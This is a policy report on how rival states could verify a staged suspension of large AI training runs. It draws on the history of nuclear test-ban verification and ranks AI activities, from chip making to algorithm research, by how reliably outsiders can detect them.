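# Verification and detectability in staged suspensions of AI training runs

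## What a staged suspension is and what must be detected

A staged suspension of AI training halts some activities first and extends to others later, under conditions the parties set in advance. It is one of a wider group of proposals for international agreements on AI, most of them from researchers who think that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe and that no state will hold back alone while a rival continues. Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control, but what an outsider can observe depends on how AI developers build and run their computers.

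If two rivals, such as the United States and China, agree to stop large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, each must know whether the other has stopped. A state that stops while its rival trains in secret may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves for this reason unless they can check on each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider the United States and China. They define a verification mechanism as anything that raises one party's confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually because it would expose a breach.

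Confidence is less than certainty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, says in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, as its test case. In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters.

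### Suspension, cap and slowdown

A suspension stops a named activity, either for a fixed period or until some condition holds. A cap allows the activity up to a fixed size, and a slowdown allows it at a reduced pace. An inspector can show a breach of a suspension by finding one forbidden run. A breach of a cap is harder to show because the inspector has to measure how big the run was. A slowdown is harder still to police because the inspector has to compare months of progress with an agreed pace, and progress in AI has no agreed unit.

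A suspension of large training runs has to define "large", usually by setting a limit on the total FLOP used in a run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The agreement bans or monitors runs above the limit and lets smaller runs continue.

Gan's model gives another reason to care whether a country halts or slows down. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, not six, because there is less and less left to copy. If the leader slows to below the pace of the follower's own research, it eventually loses its lead unless it reaches the end of the race first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead can shrink it, which leaves the leader less time to spare later. If both sides halt, the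 gap stays the same. Gan offers these figures as illustrations, not as estimates for any real country.

A suspension is staged when the parties agree at the outset that its coverage will grow and on what must happen first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt, comes with a staged path from confidence building and transparency to the full set of prohibitions. Its case for staging is partly political, since arms control has tended to grow in steps and early steps are possible before the will for a full agreement exists. Staging by detectability has a narrower basis, adding an activity to the suspension once outsiders can reliably tell whether it is going on. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions for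 roughly this reason. Individual companies can also suspend training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with part of theirs in 2026.

### From chips to a finished model

Before a training run, the developer installs thousands of AI chips in a data centre and links them with a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. By July 2024, xAI had 100,000 H100s in one installation in Memphis.

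The developer loads a model onto these chips. The model starts as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, with no useful content. The chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its output, and calculate which way each parameter should move to reduce that error. They then share their results, adjust the parameters, and take the next batch. For a state-of-the-art model, this usually continues for two to four months. The result is the same list of numbers with better values, stored in a file that its owner can copy.

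Developers divide this work into phases. Pre-training comes first, uses a broad body of data, and is usually the largest phase. Post-training then changes the finished base model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters.

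These phases overlap on the chips. Reinforcement learning consists largely of the model producing answers, so it involves a great deal of inference during training. Developers also use the output of one model as training data for the next. Erben and colleagues think that some developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which a model receives updates over long periods and no run has a clear beginning or end. The hardware rarely shows which phase is under way. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart survey points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so somebody has to check a state's claim that it is doing only inference.

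Developers are also relying more on methods applied after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many now use inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer to get a better one. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about the report on the German news site heise online, describes improvements as coming increasingly from post-training. A suspension of pre-training alone would therefore stop the largest and most conspicuous computation, but developers could still use post-training and inference-time scaling to get more out of models they already have.

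### The size of a run

Four quantities multiply to give the size of a run:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips, $P$ each chip's peak operations per second, $u$ the share of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ the duration in seconds. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format most common in training. This figure defines the H100-equivalent, the unit in which proposals often state a site's capacity. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish.

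If we assume, for illustration, that Meta's 16,384 chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation for ten weeks, or about six million seconds, they performed roughly $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A separate method uses the model's design and training data, multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens (fragments of text). For Llama 3.1 405B it gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The match is this close because we chose convenient assumptions. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of misreporting.

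An outsider rarely has all four numbers. A count of the chips gives $N$ and the manufacturer's data sheet gives $P$, but $u$ and $t$ come only from records or on-site measurement, and the normal range of $u$ alone leaves the total uncertain by a factor of three. Half as many chips running twice as long also reach the same total. A limit in FLOP therefore applies to what a set of chips has done over months, and a single visit cannot establish whether the owner complied. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement can instead set its limit in FLOP per second. An inspector can check this limit on equipment by counting chips on a single day, but it also covers machines whose work is harmless.

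The parties also have to agree on which computation counts toward the limit. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation among the things that count. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving synthetic data out, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it, though they conceded that the Act's preamble suggests including it. Two rivals who disagreed about this could, in good faith, place the same run on opposite sides of the limit.

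### Finding a site, establishing its use, proving a breach

Discussions of verification often conflate three tasks: finding the places where training could happen, establishing what the chips in a given place are computing, and proving a breach to others who did not discover it.

Finding means locating buildings and chips. A declared site is a data centre that its owner or state has reported to the monitoring body; an undeclared site is one that they should have reported but did not. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. A rival state can search for sites without the observed state's consent by using its national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception. These work best on large sites. As the training limit falls, smaller sites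 are enough for a violation, these sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement fails first in the search for hidden capacity.

Finding a data centre does little to establish what its chips are computing. A satellite image may show cooling equipment on a scale that only a data centre needs, but the chips inside could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors might also check a declared site by re-execution, running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the reported result, and learn nothing about a second site that nobody has reported. Baker and colleagues therefore build their scheme around two separate tasks, verifying that declared uses of computing are what the owner claims and verifying that no undeclared uses exist.

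A government may learn of a secret run from an agent or an intercepted message and be sure of it, yet be unable to convince anyone else without exposing the source. Baker and colleagues note that a state can gather national intelligence alone, but they list as a drawback that third parties find it hard to verify. A right of challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, helps because inspectors who are admitted can report what they find for others to judge. If the host refuses, the agreement can treat the refusal as a violation and as grounds for presuming a worse one, an approach with a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation.

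Even a proven breach may not matter much. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment on verifying START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms. It distinguished collecting information from judging how significant the cheating was and from being able to respond in time.

### Missed violations, false alarms and timely detection

A missed violation is a breach that a method fails to detect, and a false alarm is a warning when no breach has occurred. Every method has a detection limit, the smallest site or run it can reliably detect, and missed violations become common below that limit. Making a method more sensitive usually lowers the limit but produces more false alarms.

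When violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose that analysts screen 1,000 industrial sites, one of which hides a forbidden run, using a method that flags 95 per cent of sites with a forbidden run and 2 per cent of sites without one. They will probably flag the site with the run, along with about twenty others. These numbers are invented, but any agreement that relies on remote screening will face the same problem. Each alarm requires an inspection and erodes some goodwill, and a government that mistakes a false alarm for proof of a violation may restart its own training and end the suspension.

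Nuclear safeguards address this problem with numerical goals. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that in 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA values for four goals: the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. For an AI suspension, the training limit takes the place of the quantity of material, and the parties would have to agree on the other three values.

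The probability of detection a regime needs depends on the regime's purpose. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, because the rival would respond by restarting. A state that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent threshold depends on payoffs Gan assumed, but more generally, a regime that can deter a calculating government may be far too weak for anyone who thinks a single successful violation would be a disaster.

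Detection is timely if it leaves enough time to act. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The IAEA uses conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is about 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Gan's equivalent for AI is that the delay before detection plus the delay before the response takes effect must be shorter than the time the violator needs to catch up with the leader's frozen position. That catch-up time shrinks during the pause if the stock of chips keeps growing. In his scenario, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Detection ten months after a violation begins could therefore be soon enough if the violation began at the start of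 the pause, but would be too late if it began a year in.

An inspector who comes once a year can miss a training run entirely if it lasts two to four months. Erben and colleagues compare the points at which a developer could notify a regulator, from infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training to the day the run finishes. Notice at the end gives a perfectly accurate figure but is, in their words, "too late for preventive governance". They recommend notice when the developer commits its resources, between a few days and two weeks before the start. A state that means to cheat will give no notice, so its rival has to rely on earlier traces. Construction and chip deliveries may reveal a new site, but an existing data centre that switches to forbidden work may show no sign until the run starts. Once the run is over, shutting the site down does not recover the model, because copies may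 be anywhere and running one takes far fewer chips than training it did. Late discovery can still help if the other side has time to restart before the advantage becomes decisive, but the suspension will already have failed to prevent the run.

### The case for starting with the detectable

Wasil and colleagues expect states to be much more willing to agree on rules that they can reliably verify, and this reasoning seems sound. If nobody can check a ban, it restrains only those who would have complied anyway, and each side has reason to suspect the other. A ban on a conspicuous activity can begin sooner, survive more distrust, and give inspectors practice before they take on harder tasks. However, the most visible activity may not be the most dangerous. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as computing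 power, so a durable halt has to address all three; otherwise gains in one can offset limits on another. This is a stronger reason not to stop at the first stage than not to begin there, since better algorithms take time to make up for missing computation. It is uncertain how much time they would take, and methods for checking everything else have to improve during that period.

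## How nuclear test bans followed what could be detected

Nuclear test bans are the closest precedent for banning the detectable part of an activity first. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to all nuclear testing. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The usual explanation is that nobody could reliably tell an underground test from an earthquake. That was much of the reason, but seismology turned out to be better than the negotiators believed, and many of those who doubted it also wanted to keep testing.

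### The experts' network of 1958

In July and August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They had little difficulty with most environments. A one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) in the air makes pressure waves that listening posts can record and scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. The sound of even a small explosion under the ocean carries for 10,000 kilometres, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference, which the CIA later released.

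A deep underground explosion may leak no debris, leaving only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Detecting an event and identifying it therefore became separate problems, much as finding a data centre is separate from establishing what its chips compute. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the existing American system could detect nearly all underground explosions of ten kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear.

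The experts hoped to identify explosions by "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations should first move down. The Western scientists wanted clear signals at five stations before trusting the result. To calibrate the method, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957 (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

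The number of stations the network needed depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Americans calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation rejected that number and proposed 100 to 110. The Western side then suggested aiming for five kilotons, and the conference agreed on 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, which it claimed would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The five-kiloton limit therefore reflected both seismology and the number of foreign-staffed posts the Soviet government would accept.

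According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts thought an inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for fresh shafts, tunnels and excavations. To prove a violation, the team might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

### New data and the big hole

The United States challenged the experts' claim less than five months later. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that, based on underground tests in Nevada the previous October (part of the Hardtack II series), the same network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then testified to Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

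Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was approximately zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated the network's ability to detect small events, and used a poor conversion from magnitude to explosive yield. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, adds that even some Air Force scientists doubted the earthquake figures, but the work was so highly classified that correcting them took several years.

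A second objection was theoretical. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, proposed that a test could be made harder to detect by setting off the bomb inside a very large cavity. If the cavity is big enough, the surrounding rock flexes and springs back instead of being crushed, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton test could be made to look like half a kiloton. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

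Small chemical explosions in cavities later supported the theory, though with a factor below 300. But a large enough cavity would be hard to dig. Robert Bacher, a Caltech scientist who reviewed the idea for the government, thought that a ten-kiloton test would need about a million cubic metres. When the United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, it budgeted a year and $3.2 million to prepare it. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, even though it did not have to hide the work. None of this disproved decoupling, and negotiators find it hard to answer an evasion that nobody can rule out, however impractical it may be.

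In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning nuclear tests in stages, according to what could be detected. He asked Khrushchev whether they could put an agreement into effect "in phases", beginning with the atmosphere, where automatic on-site inspection would not be necessary. Khrushchev refused, arguing that all tests could be policed and that the Americans would continue testing underground and in space. In a later letter, *Letter From Eisenhower to Khrushchev*, Eisenhower urged him to stop all tests "which can now be effectively controlled" and proposed joint research to follow.

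In February 1960 the Americans offered to include underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 in a test ban, a threshold they took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, provided that both sides also refrained from smaller tests while scientists worked on detecting them. This was effectively a staged suspension. The main questions left for a summit in Paris that May were the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium on smaller tests. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the prospect of agreement at the summit disappeared, although nothing in the science had changed.

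### A moratorium without monitoring

The three powers stopped testing while they talked. Their moratorium began in the autumn of 1958 and lasted almost three years, although nobody ever built a control post. A test in the atmosphere would have been hard to hide, but the Americans were largely guessing about small underground tests. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy that detecting a low-yield Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Some military officers claimed that the Soviets were already cheating, and a scientific panel that summer could not say whether they were right.

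On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government publicly announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb in the atmosphere the next day, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. Richards and Zavales note that the test series, the largest the Soviets had yet held, had obviously been in preparation for some time. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

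The Americans were not ready. Their weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. Their first test, two weeks later, yielded 2.6 kilotons. Even a perfect seismic network would have made little difference, because it could not have detected design work. The moratorium stopped explosions but left each side free to prepare for the next ones, which gave an advantage to the side that did. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if one party kept its chips, data and plans ready to resume.

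### Three inspections or seven

By the end of 1962, negotiations for a full ban had narrowed largely to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. The Americans had come down from 20 to between eight and ten. The Soviets had offered three in 1960, withdrawn the offer in late 1961, and then offered two or three. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the remaining gap was between seven inspections a year and three (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963).

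Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the American figures came from his rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed that there were no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave twelve inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave twenty. As seismology improved, both the number of unidentified events and the quota fell. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that in February of that year William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought that other American information might eliminate as many as half. Under Dean's rule, that meant eight to ten inspections, or four to five if half the events were eliminated. Burr and Montford report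 that Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five. The Soviets showed no interest in any number but two or three.

Seismology did not require inspecting one event in five. Suppose a state hides five tests among 45 unidentified events in a year, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Three visits would reach at least one of the tests about 30 per cent of the time, and seven visits about 59 per cent. Inspectors would improve these odds by picking the most suspicious events, but they could still visit the site of a test and find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in 1959 that the chance of a successful inspection was "very small".

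Dean also argued that a quota of three inspections would amount to one in practice. He thought inspectors would always need to keep a visit in reserve, and once they had used one, there would be a great debate about whether they could use the others.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, which applies the episode to AI, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. This fits the Soviet number better than the American one, which changed with the evidence. Khrushchev maintained that inspection was unnecessary and that he offered two or three visits only to reach agreement. He objected to what inspectors might see, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered safeguards against spying on the way to a site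 and assured him that the United States would not use inspections to gather other information. Khrushchev had some reason to doubt this, since Eisenhower had spoken in 1959 of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

A compromise on five inspections might not have been enough either. According to the State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, Washington wanted the Americans and British to choose which events to inspect in the Soviet Union and to supply 70 per cent of the inspectors. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections before the procedure, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted most of the procedure settled first.

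### What the 1963 treaty left out

In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not insist on a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no verification provisions because each side expected its own national technical means to be enough to monitor compliance. Underground explosions remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing state's borders.

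Ease of detection helps to explain why the negotiators moved so fast, but it does not fully explain where they drew the line. In 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, had judged that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect, and the treaty banned them anyway. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and they also spread fallout, which had turned public opinion around the world against testing. Underground tests were hard to verify, but the people whose support Kennedy needed also wanted to keep them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in the Senate on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Richards and Zavales think that a full ban would probably have lacked the votes in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

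The years after 1963 are a better test of how much detection mattered. First motion proved unreliable because background noise often hides the start of a signal, but seismologists found they could tell explosions from earthquakes by their surface waves, the slow ripples that spread along the ground. Among events that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, earthquakes produce surface waves more than six times as large on average as explosions do. By the late 1960s, this comparison and a new worldwide network of instruments had brought monitoring to the level the United States had asked for in 1963.

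A ban on all but small underground tests did not follow soon afterwards, though it should have if poor detection had been the real obstacle. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, or about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' development of nuclear weapons. It greatly reduced fallout, which probably also weakened public pressure for a full ban. The treaty also set no date or technical standard for extending the ban to underground tests, so no country was obliged to act when seismology improved.

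### From the threshold treaty to a full ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. By then seismologists could identify events of magnitude 4.5, equivalent to about five kilotons at the Nevada Test Site. The limit was about thirty times higher than detection required, and it left both governments free to keep developing most kinds of weapon.

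Because the treaty was a cap, monitors also had to measure each explosion, and the same yield produces different magnitudes in different rock. Richards and Zavales quote the relations that seismologists later established, with $m$ for magnitude and $Y$ for yield in kilotons:

$$m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y$$

$$m_{\text{Semipalatinsk}} = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, would register a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would get roughly 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the test was a flagrant violation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear violation of any test ban treaty.

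The two governments addressed the problem in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while the other's scientists measured the yield on site. The scientists tracked the expanding shock wave with a cable in a hole near the bomb, giving them a direct measurement to compare with the seismic record. The change was mainly political. Gorbachev let American scientists into a site far more sensitive than most of the places where Khrushchev had refused to let inspectors investigate earthquakes. The threshold treaty finally entered into force in 1990, with new rules that allowed on-site measurements.

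The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996 and prohibits all nuclear explosions. By coincidence, its seismic network also has 170 stations, but it can detect much smaller events than the experts of 1958 thought theirs could. Detection had been good enough to verify a ban on all but small tests since about 1970, so the end of the Cold War probably influenced the treaty's date more than advances in detection did.

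The comprehensive treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and by Baker's count eight had still not done so in 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. American opponents, including George W. Bush, argued that nobody could verify the treaty, although Burr and Montford note that monitors could by then detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability. Most nuclear powers have refrained from testing since the 1990s under their own moratoria, which India and Pakistan broke. The monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

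## Ranking AI activities by how reliably they can be detected

Nuclear test-ban negotiators could classify tests by whether the bomb went off in the air, under water, in space or underground. AI work has no such natural divisions because the same chips can do most of it, so the parties to a suspension have to decide what counts as a separate activity. They then need a way to judge which activities outsiders can reliably detect.

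### Five questions

Negotiators first describe each activity narrowly enough for an inspector to recognise a breach. They can rank "training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP" but not "developing dangerous AI". They then ask five questions about each activity.

- **How large is its physical trace?** Chips, buildings, heat and electricity are hard to hide in quantity. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on what outsiders can check, points out that computing resources are measurable, for example by operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices. A new algorithm may leave no trace beyond a few pages of text.
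- **How easily can an outsider tell it from permitted work?** The answer depends on what the agreement permits. If every chip in a building must be off, any activity is a breach. If the chips may run models but not train them, someone has to find out what they are computing.
- **How many places must monitors watch?** Ten factories are easier to cover than a thousand server rooms.
- **What access do monitors need?** Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by this test. A state can use five of them alone: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need inspectors inside data centres, chip plants or AI companies. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need rules on how manufacturers build the hardware.
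- **Does detection come before the harm?** Evidence that arrives after a state has trained and copied a model comes too late to stop it.

The ranking should assume that a state is trying to hide its activities. Scher and Thiergart expect unrestricted developers to put large training runs in a few large data centres. Under a ban, they expect a violator to spread the work over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. An activity that is easy to detect today may therefore be much harder to detect once an agreement forbids it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers can spread training across sites with almost no loss of efficiency. On that assumption, monitors have to cover small data centres too.

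An activity's worst answer to the five questions should roughly determine its rank, with the other answers separating close cases. The scores should not be added together, because a good answer to one question cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a training run may draw as much power as a town, but that does not help if monitors learn its purpose only a year later.

### Missile silos and fermenters

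Inspectors often need closer access to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and closer access exposes secrets. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that this trade-off explains much of the history of arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the two look different, develop along different paths, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology may learn a lot that is unrelated to the agreement.

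Long-range missiles show how distinguishability can make an agreement possible. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flight. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known pads above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed in the SALT talks to limit missiles. Integration was low throughout, since long-range rockets did little except carry warheads and launch spacecraft.

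Biotechnology is at the other extreme. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The plant around it may also contain valuable commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley thinks the technology made it harder to agree on one, but also blames political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

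Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to have the best prospects for technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few uses. They call the opposite combination a "dead zone", where monitors need close access but states consider it too risky to grant. Between these extremes, states can usually find some arrangement. For example, they accept intrusive inspections of nuclear plants because these reveal little about the rest of a country's forces, and they monitor warships from a distance because warships are easy to recognise.

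The paper tests this theory on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. It codes 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate support and five as neutral. This record is good but not independent, because the same people developed the theory and judged the fit. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, though the lack of a treaty on cars and trucks may only mean that nobody wanted one.

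A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in the "dead zone" of arms control. It argues that an "IAEA for AI" would fail because checking large general-purpose models would expose their algorithms, training data and intended uses. If that is true of every AI activity, ranking the activities by how reliably they can be detected is pointless.

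But they are asking whether outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI, and a suspension of large training runs does not depend on that. A run above the training limit is a breach whether a bank or an army ordered it. Monitors instead have to tell training from inference, which is also difficult but depends on what the chips are doing rather than on anyone's intentions. Daley puts large computing clusters between silos and biotechnology. They are conspicuous industrial installations, but one cluster may serve companies, spies and soldiers. Someone checking a training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, so integration remains a problem even for the activities that are easiest to distinguish.

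Distinguishability can also change. Putting missiles in silos made them easier for inspectors to identify, although the superpowers did it to protect them from attack. Satellites became harder to classify. When the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, American officials were confident that they could recognise a satellite that carried one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it did not belong there. A ranking of AI activities could go out of date in the same way, probably faster.

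### The ranking

The table gives this report's own ranking of AI activities, from most to least reliably detectable. The ranking assumes that a capable state is trying to hide the activity and that monitors use the methods available in 2026.

| Activity | Physical trace | Told from permitted work | Places to watch | Access needed | Before the harm? | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
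| 1. Making advanced chips | Large | Fairly easily | Very few | Inspectors in chip plants | Yes, by months or years | Few plants can do it, and they depend on even fewer suppliers |
| 2. Building large data centres | Large | Fairly easily | Many | None for the largest | Yes, by months | Construction is visible, but ordinary data centres look similar |
| 3. Running large data centres | Large | Easily, if all must be off | Many | Little, except to confirm a shutdown | Usually | On or off is a simple question once monitors know the site |
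| 4. Large pre-training | Large, but can be spread out | With difficulty | Every site with enough chips | Inspectors, records or special hardware | Only if caught during the run | The same chips may be running finished models |
| 5. Post-training | Medium or small | With great difficulty | More sites than for pre-training | Inspectors, records or special hardware | Doubtful | It can be much smaller, and much of it is inference |
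| 6. Large-scale inference for AI research | Large | Hardly at all | Every large site | The content of the work | Doubtful | Only its purpose separates it from ordinary use |
| 7. Research on algorithms | Very small | Hardly at all | Almost anywhere | Staff and documents | Rarely | Ideas may need few chips to develop and none to carry away |

Some of these rankings are close. Chip making ranks first because few firms can do it. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who favour a pause, only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German company for its mirrors. But an outsider cannot see how many AI chips leave a factory that also makes phone processors. A state without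 inspection rights should therefore rank data centre construction first, because satellites can find at least the largest sites.

Post-training and research inference also rank close together. Research inference may use far more chips, but an inspector with full access to a site could in principle see that post-training was changing a model's parameters. The same inspector would have to read what people were asking the model to do to recognise research inference.

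The largest gap is between running data centres and pre-training, because monitors can detect the activities above it mostly by observing equipment, but for those below it they have to know what the equipment is computing. Harack and colleagues find the same divide, saying that states acting alone can see the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power but cannot reliably tell what its computers do. They think nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation if states adopted them today, but that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. The UN brief seems more optimistic, as it lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things monitors could verify now or in the near future. The two assessments may be compatible, since "the near future" could easily mean five years.

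Running data centres ranks high only because the table covers just whether they are on or off. A rule that simple would stop even hospitals and banks from using AI. Negotiators often face this trade-off, because a broader ban is easier to police but stops more useful activity. They can also try to make permitted work look different from banned work, as happened by accident with missile silos. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, combines the two approaches. It would let the monitoring body restrict the links between chips so that they could run models but not train large ones. If monitors still could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

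### Danger, displacement and stockpiles

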